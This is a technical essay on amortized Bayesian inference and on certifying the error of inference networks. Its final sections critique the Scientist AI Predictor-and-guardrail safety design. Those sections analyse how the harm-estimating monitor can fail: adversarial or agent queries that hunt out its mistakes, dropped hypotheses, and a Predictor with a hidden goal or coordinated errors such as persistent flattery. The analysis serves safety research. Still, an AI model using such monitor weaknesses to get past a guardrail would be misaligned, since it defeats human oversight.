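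The basic idea is to draw random bits s, compute f(s) with a one-way function f, and observe only f(s). Simulating from this model is easy. But a posterior sample is an s that produces the observed value, so anyone who could sample from the posterior could invert f.

Gupta and colleagues wanted to show this for priors that a diffusion model can represent. This makes the construction harder because a network of polynomial size has to approximate the gradient of the log-density after any amount of noise is added, and at medium noise levels many pairs of s and f(s) blur together. They therefore hide each bit of f(s) in the fine detail of a Gaussian number. If the bit is 1, the number is a multiple of a small spacing ε, and otherwise it lies halfway between two multiples. A lot of noise hides the spacing, so the numbers look like ordinary Gaussians. When there is little noise, rounding the part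 that encodes s identifies the pair. The diffusion model can therefore sample quickly from the prior, but conditioning on the part that encodes f(s) still requires inverting f.

They prove that if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can sample even roughly from all such posteriors. This holds even if the sampler is allowed to fail completely on 10% of measurements and, on the rest, to be off by a distance of 0.1, with larger errors in 10% of its samples. If some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, the sampling time is exponential in the number of measurements, and drawing from the prior until a sample fits the measurements is close to the best general method. Particle methods, which converge to the correct posterior as the number of particles grows, would also need more than polynomially many particles.

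In amortized inference, this failure would produce a large amortization gap. Suppose s has 256 bits and f(s) determines it uniquely. The posterior then puts all its probability on one value of s. A variational family of independent bits contains this distribution, so the variational gap is zero. A network that has learned nothing about s assigns the correct value a probability of 2^(−256), so its amortization gap under forward KL is 177 nats on every input.

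More simulated data would not solve this. Anyone can quickly generate pairs of s and f(s), so if training on such pairs reliably produced an accurate network, anyone could invert f, which the cryptographic assumption rules out. This is consistent with McNamara and colleagues' proof that forward KL training finds the best function, which applies to infinitely wide networks. To rule out even polynomial-size networks found with unlimited computation, we need the slightly stronger assumption that no polynomial-size circuit can invert f, which cryptographers often make too.

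Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that people use approximate posterior samplers every day with decent results. They conclude that a theory of why these methods work has to assume something about the data, since their own distribution is "not very 'nice'". The gravitational-wave network is a more favorable case, since importance weighting would almost certainly have failed if finding the network's posteriors were as hard as inverting a 256-bit one-way function.

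## Can the error of a deployed system be bounded or certified?

Only in part. With enough simulated data, we can limit how often an inference network fails on average. For a single real input, we can get useful warning signs but rarely a guarantee, and no general method covers every input. A certificate could make any of these claims:

- Averaged over a test distribution, the error is at most ε.
- For this particular input, the error is at most ε.
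- For every input the system could receive, the error is at most ε.

A network that is exact on 99.9% of inputs and useless on the rest can satisfy the first claim and still fail badly on the input we care about. The table groups the main methods by the inputs they cover.

| Method | Result | Inputs covered | Needs p(x,z)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation-based calibration | test for miscalibration | average over simulations | no |
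| Symmetric divergence | estimate of both KLs | average over simulations | yes |
| Held-out tests | limit on the failure rate | average over test distribution | depends on what counts as failure |
| PAC-Bayes | limit on the loss | average over training distribution | depends on the loss |
| Conformal regions | guaranteed coverage | average over simulations | no |
| Pareto k̂ | warning sign | one input | yes |
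| Posterior error bounds | limit on errors in means and variances | one input | yes |
| Local classifier test | test for differences | one input | no |

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

The total variation distance between q and the posterior is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. As *From Tail Universality to Bernstein-von Mises* (2025) points out, a single limit on this distance therefore covers all events at once. Pinsker's inequality, which *Stability-based Generalization Bounds for Variational Inference* (2025) uses in an equivalent form, gives such a limit from either direction of KL:

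largest error in any event's probability ≤ √(KL/2).

If the KL divergence between q and the exact posterior is 0.02 nats, Pinsker's inequality implies that the probabilities they assign to any event differ by at most √(0.02/2) = 0.1. So if q gives a diagnosis a probability of 30%, its exact posterior probability is between 20% and 40%.

This bound is much less helpful for rare events. If q gives a diagnosis a probability of 1%, the true probability could be anywhere from 0 to 11%. Limiting the error to 0.001 would require a KL of 0.000002 nats, but Cremer and colleagues could determine log p(x) on MNIST only to within 0.1 nats. The inequality guarantees nothing when the KL is 2 nats or more, and their average inference gap on MNIST was 2.77 nats.

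Suppose q matches the posterior except that it drops one hypothesis with a posterior probability of 1% and scales up the rest. The reverse KL is −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats, while the forward KL is infinite. No event's probability is off by more than 0.01, so q works well for many purposes. But q rules out the dropped hypothesis completely, which is dangerous if that hypothesis is a rare fatal disease. If we then use q as the prior for the next test result, no amount of evidence can raise the disease's probability above zero.

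Means and variances can also be wrong, because a small amount of probability far away can change them greatly. In *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds*, Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) construct cases where the reverse KL is below 0.12 nats but the posterior variance exceeds q's by an arbitrarily large factor. In other cases, the KL is below 0.9 nats but q's mean is wrong by an arbitrarily large number of posterior standard deviations.

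### Calibration on simulated inputs

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, check a posterior approximation without computing any KL. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) works as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and x from the likelihood.
2. Draw 99 samples from the network's q for x.
3. For one coordinate of z, count how many samples lie below the true value.
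4. Repeat for many simulated pairs and plot a histogram of the counts.

If q is the exact posterior, the true value is one more draw from it, so every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. A U-shaped histogram of these counts means q is too narrow on average, a hump means it is too wide, and a slope indicates bias. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) used a related check, how often posterior regions contain the true value, in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* and found that all the simulation-based methods they benchmarked could produce overconfident posteriors.

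A flat histogram doesn't guarantee that the network's posteriors are accurate. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* notes that a network that ignores x and always outputs the prior passes this check perfectly. In the earlier sensor example, where z has a standard Gaussian prior and x is z plus noise of variance 1, the prior mean of 0 is below the posterior mean by 1 when x is 2 and above it by 1 when x is −2. The prior is also wider than the posterior, but over all x these errors cancel exactly in the histogram.

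Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that this weakness comes from ranking only the parameters. They recommend also ranking the likelihood p(x|z) of the true z among the likelihoods of the samples. In the sensor example, the true z has a higher likelihood than a draw from the prior about 70% of the time, instead of the 50% expected from exact posterior samples, so a network that outputs the prior now fails the check. SBC can in principle detect any mismatch if we choose suitable quantities of this kind and run enough simulations.

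Another remedy is to check different kinds of input separately, as *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) recommends. Standard practice still relies largely on pooled checks. For example, the default diagnostics in *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a Python package for amortized inference, summarize posteriors for many datasets at once. *Simulation-Based Inference for Cluster Cosmology with Set-Based Neural Network Architectures* (2026) supplements SBC with a joint coverage test called TARP, because SBC on single parameters can miss errors in how the parameters depend on each other. Its network passed both tests, with a barely noticeable tendency toward overconfidence.

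If we can evaluate p(x,z) and q(z), we can measure the average error instead of only testing for it. Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, draws a simulated pair (z, x) and a sample z̃ from q, and computes

d = log( p(x,z)/q(z) ) − log( p(x,z̃)/q(z̃) ).

The average of d over simulated inputs equals the average width of the simple sandwich bound, which is the sum of the two KL divergences. Since the simulations are independent, we can also compute a confidence interval for this average. If the average sum is 0.04 nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the average error in an event's probability to 0.1.

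The confidence interval can mislead when large errors are rare. Domke used 100 simulations per estimate. If the network gives zero probability to a hypothesis that is true in 1% of cases, a single simulation in which it is true makes d infinite. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 simulations includes such a case, and the estimate then misses the error.

### Zero failures in 3,000 tests

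Suppose a network fails on a fraction r of inputs, and we test it on 3,000 independent ones. The probability of seeing no failure is (1 − r)^3000, which is 5% when r is 0.0998%. So if no test fails, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure.

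We also need to recognize failures. A simulated pair provides only one exact posterior sample, which isn't enough to judge q's accuracy on that input. We can check whether the true z lies outside a region to which q gives 99.99% probability, but even exact inference fails this test on average once in 10,000 inputs.

The limit applies only to the distribution that generated the tests. If the network fails on one kind of input that makes up 0.01% of simulations but 10% of real queries, it will fail on a tenth of the queries it receives in use, yet 3,000 simulated tests have a 74% chance of including none of these inputs. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (2025) defines an amortized approximator only relative to a particular joint distribution of inputs and targets. In *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under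 Model Misspecification* (2025), networks trained only on simulations were miscalibrated on held-out data from a process that the simulator described imperfectly. On a Gaussian task, methods that also used 1,000 calibration pairs from this process produced nearly uniform ranks.

PAC-Bayes bounds provide a limit on the average loss for new inputs without a separate test set. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains the idea with a bound by McAllester. Here "prior" and "posterior" refer to distributions over the network's weights, π chosen before seeing the training data and ρ afterwards. For losses between 0 and 1 and N independent training inputs, a common version states that, with probability 1 − δ,

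average loss on new inputs ≤ training loss + √( [KL(ρ||π) + log(2√N/δ)] / 2N ).

With 50,000 training images, a KL of 5,000 nats between the two weight distributions and δ = 5%, the second term is 0.22. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 2.5 billion images at the same KL. When a simulator can produce fresh test data, 3,000 held-out tests give a much stronger guarantee for much less effort. PAC-Bayes is more useful when data are scarce and we need all of them for training.

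*Generalization in VAE and Diffusion Models* (2025) cites work by Mbacke, Clerc and Germain that derives statistical guarantees for VAEs from PAC-Bayes theory. But a bound on a VAE's average loss doesn't bound its inference gap, because log p(x) is unknown. The negative ELBO is also unbounded, so the PAC-Bayes version above doesn't apply to it directly.

### Coverage without an accurate posterior

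Conformal prediction turns any q into regions with guaranteed average coverage. Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, apply it to inference networks. For 90% regions:

1. Simulate 999 new pairs (z, x) and compute the score 1/q(z) for each, using the q that the network outputs for that x.
2. Take the 900th smallest score as the threshold.
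3. For a new input, include every z whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new pair comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000. So even if q is inaccurate, the region contains the true z with probability at least 90%, and at most 90.1% if the scores are continuous.

A network can meet this guarantee even if it ignores the measurement and always outputs the prior. In the sensor example, such a network's 90% region runs from −1.64 to 1.64 for every measurement. The exact posterior puts 98% of its probability in that region when x is 0, but only 31% when x is 4. Averaged over all measurements, the coverage is still 90%. The region also doesn't show how the probability is distributed inside it.

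Patel and colleagues therefore compare several networks and choose the one with the smallest regions. They then recompute the threshold on fresh simulations, because the choice would otherwise bias it. In this example, the exact posterior's 90% regions are 2.3 wide and the prior's are 3.3, so the comparison would rule out the useless network if a better one were available. But small regions don't bound the distance between a network's approximation and the exact posterior.

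A stronger guarantee would be 90% coverage for each input separately. According to *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction* (2025), no method can guarantee this in a meaningful way without assumptions about the distribution, and coverage can be poor for unusual groups, which are often the ones of most concern. If we can name the groups in advance, we can calibrate for each one, and Patel and colleagues describe an extension for this purpose. *CP4SBI* (2025) develops local calibration for simulation-based inference. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) guarantees coverage under a given posterior but needs samples from that posterior.

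Other researchers try to make the approximate posteriors more cautious. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) studies two ways to do this: an additional training constraint called balancing, and Bayesian neural networks. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) uses the results of simulated checks to adjust the intervals. The adjusted intervals are meant to be roughly calibrated, with no guarantee for any single dataset.

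### Checking one answer

When we can evaluate p(x,z), we can use the importance weights w = p(x,z)/q(z) to check q on the actual input. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) proposed doing this with the Pareto k̂, which measures how heavy the tail of the weights is. Li and colleagues' workflow also uses k̂. If the true value k is above 0.5, the weights have infinite variance, and if k could exceed 1, the forward KL would be infinite. Yao and colleagues consider q good when k̂ is below 0.5, usable up to 0.7 and unreliable above that.

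For the earlier Gaussian posterior with a correlation of 0.8, k is exactly 1 − v/1.8, where v is q's variance and 1.8 is the posterior's variance along its long axis. The best independent Gaussian under reverse KL has a variance of 0.36, which gives k = 0.8, so it fails the check. The best one under forward KL has a variance of 1, which gives k = 0.44, so it passes even though it ignores the correlation. A low k means that importance weighting can correct q, but q itself may still be inaccurate.

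Huggins and colleagues found the same in a model of treatment effects at eight schools. Changing the variational family lowered k̂ from 0.55 to 0.40, but the error in the standard deviations rose from 0.03 to 0.25. After weighting, the errors were small in both cases. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024) also did not find k̂ effective for judging its approximations, at least for estimates of supernova distances. In *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models*, however, k̂ did flag a participant for whom importance weighting failed.

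Huggins and colleagues bound the error itself by combining the ELBO with the CUBO, an upper bound on log p(x) equal to ½ log E_q[w²]. The forward KL is at most twice the difference between the two bounds. For the two-state example with q = (0.5, 0.5), the CUBO is −0.805 and the ELBO is −1.060, so the forward KL is at most 0.51 nats. Its actual value is 0.13. They then use the spread of q to turn this into a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which limits the errors in means and standard deviations.

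| Problem | Variational family | Bound on the error | Error in means | Error in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight schools, standard form | independent | 983 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Eight schools, rewritten model | independent | 15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Regression | independent | 8.4 | below 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Regression | with correlations | 0.39 | 0.01 | below 0.01 |

The bounds ranked the approximations sensibly but were about 40 to 900 times larger than the larger of the two errors, partly because the Wasserstein distance also includes errors in the correlations. For the eight schools, where typical values are around 10, a bound of 15 rules out very little. The approximations in these tests came from separate fits, but the same calculation works for a network's output.

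A more serious problem is that we have to estimate the CUBO from q's own samples. Suppose q assigns probability 10^−12 to the hypothesis with 1% posterior probability, instead of dropping it entirely. The exact bound on the forward KL is then 18 nats. But 100,000 samples from q will almost certainly not include that hypothesis, so k̂ gives no warning and the estimated bound is close to zero, as with the missed peak in the earlier example. Concentration inequalities can turn the estimate into a guarantee, but only if we already know a limit on the weights or their variability.

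An exact posterior sample would solve this, because it has a 1% chance of being the missing hypothesis, however little probability q gives that hypothesis. Bidirectional Monte Carlo uses such samples to compute its upper bound on log p(x), but they are available only for simulated inputs. For a real patient, we don't know which diseases caused the findings. Even if a later examination reveals them, they count as a posterior sample only if the model describes the patient correctly.

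We can certify the error for one input if we can prove that w is at most some number W for every z. Then log p(x) is at most log W, and the forward KL is at most log W − ELBO. In the two-state example, the largest weight is 0.6, so the forward KL is at most 0.55 nats. For a model with 600 diseases, the proof would have to cover all 2^600 combinations. Some models have enough structure to allow such a proof, but sampling can't replace it.

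Two other checks focus on the observed input and don't need the likelihood. *L-C2ST* (2023) trains a classifier to distinguish simulated pairs (z, x) from pairs in which the network has drawn a new z for the same x. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains that these joint samples replace samples from the true posterior, which are unavailable. We then apply the classifier at the observed x, and if it can tell the two kinds of pairs apart there, that indicates an error. *Discriminative calibration* (2023) develops classifier tests that also cover Markov chains and variational methods.

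Small errors are hard to detect this way. Even a perfect classifier reaches only 55% accuracy when the total variation distance is 0.1, and 50.5% when q omits a hypothesis with 1% posterior probability. Telling 50.5% from chance takes about 40,000 test samples. A real classifier is also an amortized network with errors of its own, and if few simulations resemble the observed input, the classifier may have learned nothing useful about that input. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't establish an upper bound on the error.

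*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) focuses the calibration check on the region that matters for the observed data. The method draws z from the approximate posterior, simulates new data from that z, and infers z again from the old and new data together. The original draws should then have uniform ranks among the new ones. In a model with 50 groups, the check revealed an error in Markov chain sampling that ordinary SBC missed even with many simulations. For inference networks, it takes almost no extra time, provided the network accepts the enlarged dataset.

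They consider it very unlikely that a biased method would stay consistent as data are added, but dropped hypotheses can be an exception. If the network drops the same hypothesis for every dataset and is otherwise exact, its outputs match exact inference under a prior that excludes that hypothesis. Such inference is consistent, so posterior SBC passes. Ordinary SBC may still detect the problem because it draws z from the true prior.

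### Adversarial queries and missing likelihoods

All the average guarantees assume that inputs arrive independently of the network's weaknesses. If a network fails on 0.1% of inputs, an attacker who can try inputs and recognize failures needs about 1,000 random attempts to find a failure. The attacker can then submit that input repeatedly, which makes the failure rate 100%. The conformal coverage guarantee also fails to hold, because the scores of the attacker's inputs are no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores.

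Checks run on each query don't depend on how often similar queries occur. Dax and colleagues' importance weights, for example, had very low efficiency on inputs altered to mislead the network. But an attacker who knows the check can search for inputs where q misses a peak of the posterior and the weights still look uniform.

Bayesian inference over a network's weights does not by itself protect against adversarial attacks. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) tested Bayesian neural networks, which average predictions over a posterior on their weights. Even relatively simple attacks worked against networks trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the attacks also defeated attempts to detect manipulated inputs from the predictive uncertainty. These posteriors are over weights, so the experiments don't measure how easily an attacker can enlarge an amortization gap.

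Only a guarantee that holds for every input would remove the attacker's advantage. Testing can't establish such a guarantee unless we can test every possible input, and the worst-case hardness of inference makes it implausible that a network of reasonable size could meet the guarantee for every model. If a model has a fast exact algorithm, as one with a short chain of hidden variables does, we can compute the correct answer to each query and don't need to certify the network.

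If we can simulate data but not evaluate the likelihood, we can't compute the importance weights, or k̂, the posterior error bounds and Domke's estimate, which depend on them. We also can't compute the likelihood, which Modrák and colleagues recommend using in SBC, although other quantities that depend on the data can replace it. That leaves rank tests, conformal regions and classifiers, none of which bounds the distance between the approximation and the posterior on a given input.

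Replacing the likelihood with a learned surrogate makes the calculations possible again but does not restore the guarantee. *Variational objectives for amortized Bayesian inference in inverse problems* (2026) separates the total error into the error from replacing the physical model with a learned surrogate and the error in approximating the surrogate's posterior. Importance weights computed with the surrogate can reveal only the second error. The first needs its own bound, and it recurs at each update if each approximate posterior becomes the prior for the next observation. *A global Lipschitz stability perspective for understanding approximate approaches* (2025) derives error bounds for such sequences of updates. These bounds can be estimated in many practical settings, but they require constants that depend on the observation model.

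## What do the gaps mean for a Scientist AI?

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would estimate how likely an action is to cause harm, so that other software can block actions that are too risky. The estimates would come from an amortized posterior, so an amortization gap could make a dangerous action look safe. Its designers argue that its answers become accurate with enough computation, but they have no bound on the error for any finite amount. Their main safety theorem addresses a different danger, that training produces a system whose errors work together toward a harmful outcome.

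### The 2025 proposal

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It has two parts. A world model generates theories about causes and effects and weights them by their posterior probability, with a prior that falls exponentially with a theory's length. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories.

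Exact averaging is intractable for a model of the whole world, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result. The Scientist AI proposal calls for this instead of Markov chains, which can be slow and have trouble moving between separate peaks of the distribution.

According to the Scientist AI proposal, a larger network and more training should always improve the inference machine, because the world model can generate unlimited training examples for it. This may be optimistic, since the disagreement between the small prior-data fitted networks discussed earlier hardly fell beyond about 10,000 simulated tables.

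The world model also depends on the inference machine, which estimates how probable each theory makes the data. Bengio and colleagues expect these estimates to be too low for theories that make inference difficult, so such theories lose posterior weight. They compare this to scientists using chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. But the same bias also makes a learned model adapt to a weak inference network, and it can favor the wrong theory. Suppose two theories have equal priors and the first has a log-likelihood 3 nats higher, which gives it a posterior probability of 95%. If the estimate is 5 nats too low for the first theory and 1 nat too low for the second, the first theory's probability drops to 27%.

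### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the idea into a more formal design at LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit. Its central part is the Predictor, Q, which takes a context x and a statement y and outputs the probability that y is true. The target is

P_n(y|x) = P_0(y|x, D_n),

where P_0 is the prior and D_n is a dataset of n observations. The dataset separates facts from claims. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth constantly accelerates upward, the dataset records only that the website stated it. Whether the claim is true remains a latent variable, and Q has to estimate its probability.

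A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements that may help answer a query. Q estimates how likely these statements are to be true, and the system averages Q's answers over several sets of them.

Before releasing an answer, the system uses Q as a guardrail. It compares the log-odds of harm, log(p/(1−p)), if it releases the answer with the log-odds if it withholds it. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds by a threshold α or more, the system withholds it. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. Q gives this a probability of 55% but also estimates a 30% chance that releasing the answer would cause harm, so the system withholds it. If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, the increase in log-odds would be 3.7.

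### Which gap affects which part?

For a single yes-or-no statement, Q can output any probability, up to rounding, so almost all of its error is amortization gap, as with the prior-data fitted networks. This gap can be small in nats even when Q badly underestimates a risk. If the posterior probability of harm is 1% and Q outputs 0.01%, the forward KL is only 0.036 nats, although Q's estimate is too low by a factor of 100.

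Q's answers to different queries can also contradict each other. Bengio and colleagues expect that in practice Q will never represent a fully consistent distribution. For the fever patient, suppose Q gives 53% for A, 53% for B and 20% for both. These answers imply a 14% chance that the patient has neither disease, which the fever rules out, so we can detect an error without knowing the posterior. But consistent answers can still be wrong, because a Q that drops a hypothesis and scales up the rest is consistent.

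For the 2025 world model, the variational family is the set of distributions over theories that the generator can produce. A network that writes theories one token at a time can represent any distribution over texts up to its maximum length, so the variational gap comes mainly from theories longer than that.

Finding all the good theories is probably the bigger problem. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared it to searching for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. Unless the search visits every point, it may miss a mountain. They suggest giving the system all existing human theories to evaluate. This keeps it from overlooking known theories but doesn't help it find theories that nobody has proposed.

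The Explainer differs from the approximate posteriors in earlier sections because it only chooses which statements to consider. If it proposes a single statement z, the system's answer is, on average,

Q(z|x) Q(y|x, z) + Q(not z|x) Q(y|x, not z).

If Q is exact, this formula gives the exact answer for any z, by the rules of probability. A poor Explainer therefore can't cause an error on its own, but it can make Q's task harder.

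Suppose the posterior probability that a user is planning an attack is 1%. Releasing an answer causes harm with probability 90% if they are and 0.1% otherwise, so the overall probability of harm is about 1.0%. If the Explainer proposes "the user is planning an attack", Q can calculate this from three fairly simple estimates. If the Explainer proposes only irrelevant statements, they don't help Q account for the possible plan. If Q then outputs 0.1%, it has in effect ignored the possibility that the user is planning an attack.

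Even having the right statement may not be enough, because the system samples from Q whether each statement is true. With 20 samples, there is an 82% chance that none includes an attack, and the average is then again 0.1%. Weighting both possibilities by their probabilities would avoid this for one statement, but 20 statements have about a million combinations to weight.

### What the accuracy argument assumes

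Bengio and colleagues begin their accuracy argument by requiring the training objective to be zero for P_n and positive for every other Predictor. Some GFlowNet losses have this property when training covers all possibilities. The requirement means that perfect training would produce P_n, but it doesn't limit the error after imperfect training.

The objective is also an average over queries, and safety-relevant queries must have some minimum weight in it. Suppose that weight is 1%, the loss is a KL divergence, and training reduces the average loss to 0.0001 nats. The average loss on the safety-relevant queries could still be 0.01 nats. Pinsker's inequality then guarantees only that the average error on those queries is at most about 7 percentage points, which is too loose a bound for detecting risks of around 1%.

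The next step is an assumption about convergence. As training continues, the share of deployment queries on which Q differs from P_n by more than δ goes to zero, and δ itself also shrinks to zero. From this they prove that Q becomes "epistemically cautious", which means that it is almost never confident where P_n is not. More precisely, for a small number ρ, Q fails on a query in either of these cases:

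- Q is below ρ/2 but P_n is above ρ.
- Q is above 1 − ρ/2 but P_n is below 1 − ρ.

With ρ = 1%, for example, Q fails if it outputs less than 0.5% for a harm whose posterior probability is more than 1%. Every failure involves an error of more than ρ/2, and by assumption such errors become vanishingly rare. The proof uses nothing else, so the result depends entirely on the convergence assumption.

The NP-hardness of inference doesn't refute the assumption, because the assumption allows errors on rare queries, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any Q with finite training may be overconfident on some queries. Problems that are hard on typical inputs, such as inverting a one-way function, pose a bigger problem for it. Suppose the query is whether the first bit of an encrypted message's key is 1. P_n may be 0 or 1, while a network of realistic size can't do much better than answering 50%.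 With unlimited computation, Q could try every key, so the assumption may still hold in the limit, but no realistic training run would get close to that limit.

Q could still be cautious about the key, because an answer of 50% isn't confident. Caution is a much weaker property than convergence, and it might be achievable where convergence isn't. Even a Predictor that always outputs 50% is cautious.

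### Does the guardrail need a bound on the error?

One objection is that exact Bayesian inference is intractable, so a guardrail with finite computation needs an estimate of its possible error. Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy guarantees are asymptotic, as is standard in learning theory. Until the limit is reached, they rely on averaging over the Explainer's proposals, conservative safety margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. They leave quantifying the uncertainty from limited computation to future work.

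A margin works well if we know the size of the error. Suppose the guardrail should approve an action only if its posterior probability of harm is below 1%. If Q is never off by more than 0.1 percentage points, the guardrail can safely approve any action for which Q outputs less than 0.9%. But if Q could be off by a full percentage point, no output is low enough, and the guardrail has to reject every action.

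The paper's margin also allows larger errors on a small share of queries. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and 0.1% of queries can be exceptions, every dangerous action could be an exception.

As the previous section showed, we can rarely guarantee a limit on the error for a single real query. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding an explicit estimator of the error in Q's risk estimates. If that estimator is another neural network, it may miss the same hypotheses as Q. Similarly, averaging reduces random variation between the Explainer's proposals but not an error that Q makes with all of them.

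Abstention seems the most promising part of the reply, but the formal guardrail rule doesn't ensure it. The rule depends only on the difference in log-odds between two estimates of the chance of harm, one with the answer released and one without. If Q outputs 50% for both, the difference is zero, and the system releases the answer (for any positive α) even though Q has provided no information about the risk. In the attack example, the exact increase in log-odds is 2.3 if the chance of harm without an answer is 0.1%. If Q leaves out the possibility of an attack, the increase is zero and the rule doesn't make the system abstain.

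A better, more cautious rule would compare the highest plausible risk of releasing the answer with the lowest plausible risk of withholding it. Suppose α is 0.5 and Q estimates a 1.0% chance of harm if the answer is released and 0.9% if it is withheld. The difference in log-odds is 0.11, which is below α, so the current rule allows the release. If each estimate could be off by half a percentage point, the difference could be as large as 1.33, and the cautious rule would block the release. The cautious rule again requires a limit on the error.

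Two points count in favor of the design. First, if Q underestimates the odds of harm by the same factor with and without a release, the errors cancel. Second, where withholding an answer does little harm, the designers can choose very wide margins and accept many false alarms. Such a guardrail may be worth having even if it wrongly rejects a fifth of harmless actions.

These advantages are smaller if the guardrail has to monitor a capable agent. Even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive, its repeated attempts select for the guardrail's mistakes, as an attacker's would. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail at least as capable as the AI it guards and suggests using extra computation at run time to find and close loopholes. The 2026 safety argument doesn't cover adversarial queries.

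So the objection mostly stands. The reply explains how to use an error bound, but a system can't set its margins until someone has found one.

### Bounding harm under the true hypothesis

Even an exact P_n can underestimate a risk if the data so far happen to favor a wrong hypothesis. In 2024, Bengio and several coauthors therefore studied bounds on the probability of harm under the unknown true hypothesis. A simple bound follows because the true hypothesis rarely loses much posterior probability.

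Let π be the current posterior probability of the true hypothesis. A new observation x multiplies 1/π by

P(x) / P(x | true hypothesis),

where P(x) is the average prediction of all hypotheses. If we average this factor over observations from the true hypothesis, the result is at most 1, so 1/π doesn't grow on average. A standard result, Ville's inequality, then implies that with probability at least 1 − ε, π never falls below ε times its prior value, however much data arrives.

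If the true hypothesis has a prior probability of at least 10% and we choose ε = 1%, its posterior probability stays above 0.1% with 99% confidence. The guardrail can then consider every hypothesis above 0.1% and use the highest probability of harm among them. In the attack example, treating the planned attack as one of these hypotheses raises the estimate from 1.0% to 90%. This rule is very cautious and would cause many false alarms.

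The bound is also more sensitive to a missing hypothesis than the average. If the network misses the planned-attack hypothesis, the estimated bound falls from 90% to 0.1%. Even an exact sampler drawing 100 samples per run would miss a hypothesis with 0.1% posterior probability in more than 90% of runs.

The prior is another obstacle. If each additional bit of description halves a theory's prior, a true theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down has a prior probability of about 2^(−1000). The guardrail would then have to consider an enormous number of hypotheses, and some of them would probably predict harm from almost any action.

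### Why the safety theorem leaves out honest mistakes

The safety theorem addresses the worry that Q might pursue a hidden goal. Its main precaution is that training never rewards Q for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, deploying it raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit compared with always abstaining. They then group Predictors by their training loss and prove that

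probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any loss level before training, and C is the largest factor by which training increases that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. The proof is short because the limit applies at every loss level, and so to the average over levels. Showing that R and C are small is difficult, and the paper acknowledges that nobody can compute either in practice.

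They argue that R is small because serious harm takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 conversation turns per user. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^(−20,000). They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

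The argument doesn't extend to harm that a single error can cause, because the same calculation then gives a 1% share of dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues therefore exclude harm caused by honest, uncoordinated errors due to limited data or computation. LawZero (2026) repeats this limitation in its press release and adds that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

However, errors can look coordinated even without a hidden goal. Suppose Q has dropped the hypothesis that constant flattery can harm a vulnerable user. It will then misjudge all 10,000 turns in the same way. If one network in 100 drops this hypothesis, the share of dangerous Predictors is about 1%, not 10^(−20,000).

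Such a network counts as dangerous under the paper's definition if it causes enough harm, so the theorem still holds. But R may be too large for the bound to be useful. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous Predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors resemble common ones. This is a serious possibility for amortized networks, because the same weights produce all their answers.

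They also offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C is small. If Q converges to P_n, and a guardrail based on P_n would be safe, then the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This argument doesn't depend on how rare dangerous Predictors are, but it makes safety depend entirely on closing the amortization gap.

### What researchers have built so far

Some experiments with language models come close to what the Explainer would have to do. The 2025 proposal cites work by Hu and colleagues from 2024, who fine-tuned language models with a GFlowNet objective. They treated the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, as a latent variable z and trained the model to sample it approximately from the posterior

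p(z | question, answer) ∝ p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z).

Suppose a model can write two chains of thought for a question. It writes the first with probability 30% and the second with probability 70%. It then gives the correct answer 90% of the time after the first chain and 10% of the time after the second. Given the correct answer, the posterior probabilities of the two chains are 79% and 21%. Training that only maximizes reward would favor only the first chain, whereas the GFlowNet objective is meant to keep both in these proportions. Keeping both matters if the less likely explanation is the one that predicts harm.

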